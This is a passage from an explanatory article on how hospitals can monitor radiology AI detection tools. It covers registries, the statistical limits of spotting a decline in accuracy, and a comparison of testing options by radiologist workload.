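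The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry monitors detection tools on a larger scale. Hospitals submit AI results and anonymised reports, and language models extract the diagnosis from each report. The College calls this diagnosis a "surrogate ground truth". Hospitals can track their agreement rate over time and compare it with that of other sites that use AI for the same purpose. A sudden fall is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate may mean either that the AI is still accurate or that radiologists have grown used to its mistakes.

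Extracting diagnoses from reports adds errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language models, including GPT-4o, to look for bleeding in the reports of 29,766 head CT scans, and the best had an AUC of only 0.78. Newer models probably read reports better, but even a perfect reading would recover only what the radiologist wrote.

A gradual decline in the AI's accuracy is hard to spot when a hospital sees few cases of a disease. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients with the disease each month and the AI has a sensitivity of 90%. It will miss two a month on average, but by chance alone it will miss four or more in about one month out of eight. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss four a month on average, and the hospital would need many months of data to be sure that anything had changed.

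Many hospitals do not monitor AI at all. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI in 2024, a figure that covers every kind of AI. The radiologists who spoke to Chow and colleagues mainly blamed the lack of monitoring on too little time and money. One had done the work unpaid, and another said that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring.

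### Choosing a test the department can afford

The table lists the main options for a lung-clot tool like the one in the American study, ordered from least to most work for radiologists in the first year.

| Option | Approximate work | What it misses | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review disagreements | 33 scans reread for every 1,000 | Cases that the AI and the radiologist both got wrong | Radiologists who did not write the original reports |
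| Also review a sample of agreements | 300 more scans reread | Rare shared errors, and any that the new reader repeats | Radiologists in the department or at a partner hospital |
| Insert known cases | A few hundred confirmed cases to collect, then little work for each test | Problems with scanners or patients not represented in the set | Medical physicists or IT staff, with a radiologist |
| Run a full local study | About 1,400 scans with unaided readings and an independent reference standard | Later changes, and weaknesses in small groups of patients | Several hospitals together, with a statistician |

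Reviewing disagreements is the natural place to start, because it catches errors that may still be affecting patients. It can also show whether the AI or the radiologist is right more often in these cases, as long as the reviewers don't know which answer came from the AI.

Having specialists also review a sample of agreements is the only way to look for shared errors without much extra work, but a sample of 300 scans can rule out only a serious problem. If specialists find no clots in 300 scans that the AI and the clinician both read as negative, the true rate of missed clots could still be as high as 1%, enough to lower the AI's sensitivity from 85% to 78% in the earlier example. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 scans. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for software that reports normal X-rays by itself, with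 radiologists reading a random selection of them. In breast screening, where missed cancers are much rarer, linking the results to later cancer diagnoses makes more sense.

Known cases are most useful after a software update. Staff can run the same confirmed images through the old and new versions and see which results change. A department could also slip such cases into radiologists' worklists to test how they respond to the AI, but it would need to tell radiologists about the practice in general and make sure no test report reached a real patient's file. The set of cases will gradually go out of date. Developers must not have access to it, or they could train the AI on the answers.

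A full study is worth the expense when a tool will replace a human reader or clinicians will cancel biopsies because of its results. For a tool that only changes the order of the worklist, a silent trial and a regular review of disagreements may be enough, as long as radiologists still read every scan promptly.

Vendors can help with data and software, but one radiologist told Chow and colleagues that vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". Small hospitals can't easily test a tool alone. Some of the British radiologists Chow's team interviewed wanted regional imaging networks to do more of the testing, and one suggested that the networks build shared sets of confirmed cases. A clinic with a single radiologist could then have its tool tested on several hundred cases without that radiologist having to collect or reread them. The clinic would need to add only enough local scans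 to check that the tool works with its own equipment and patients.
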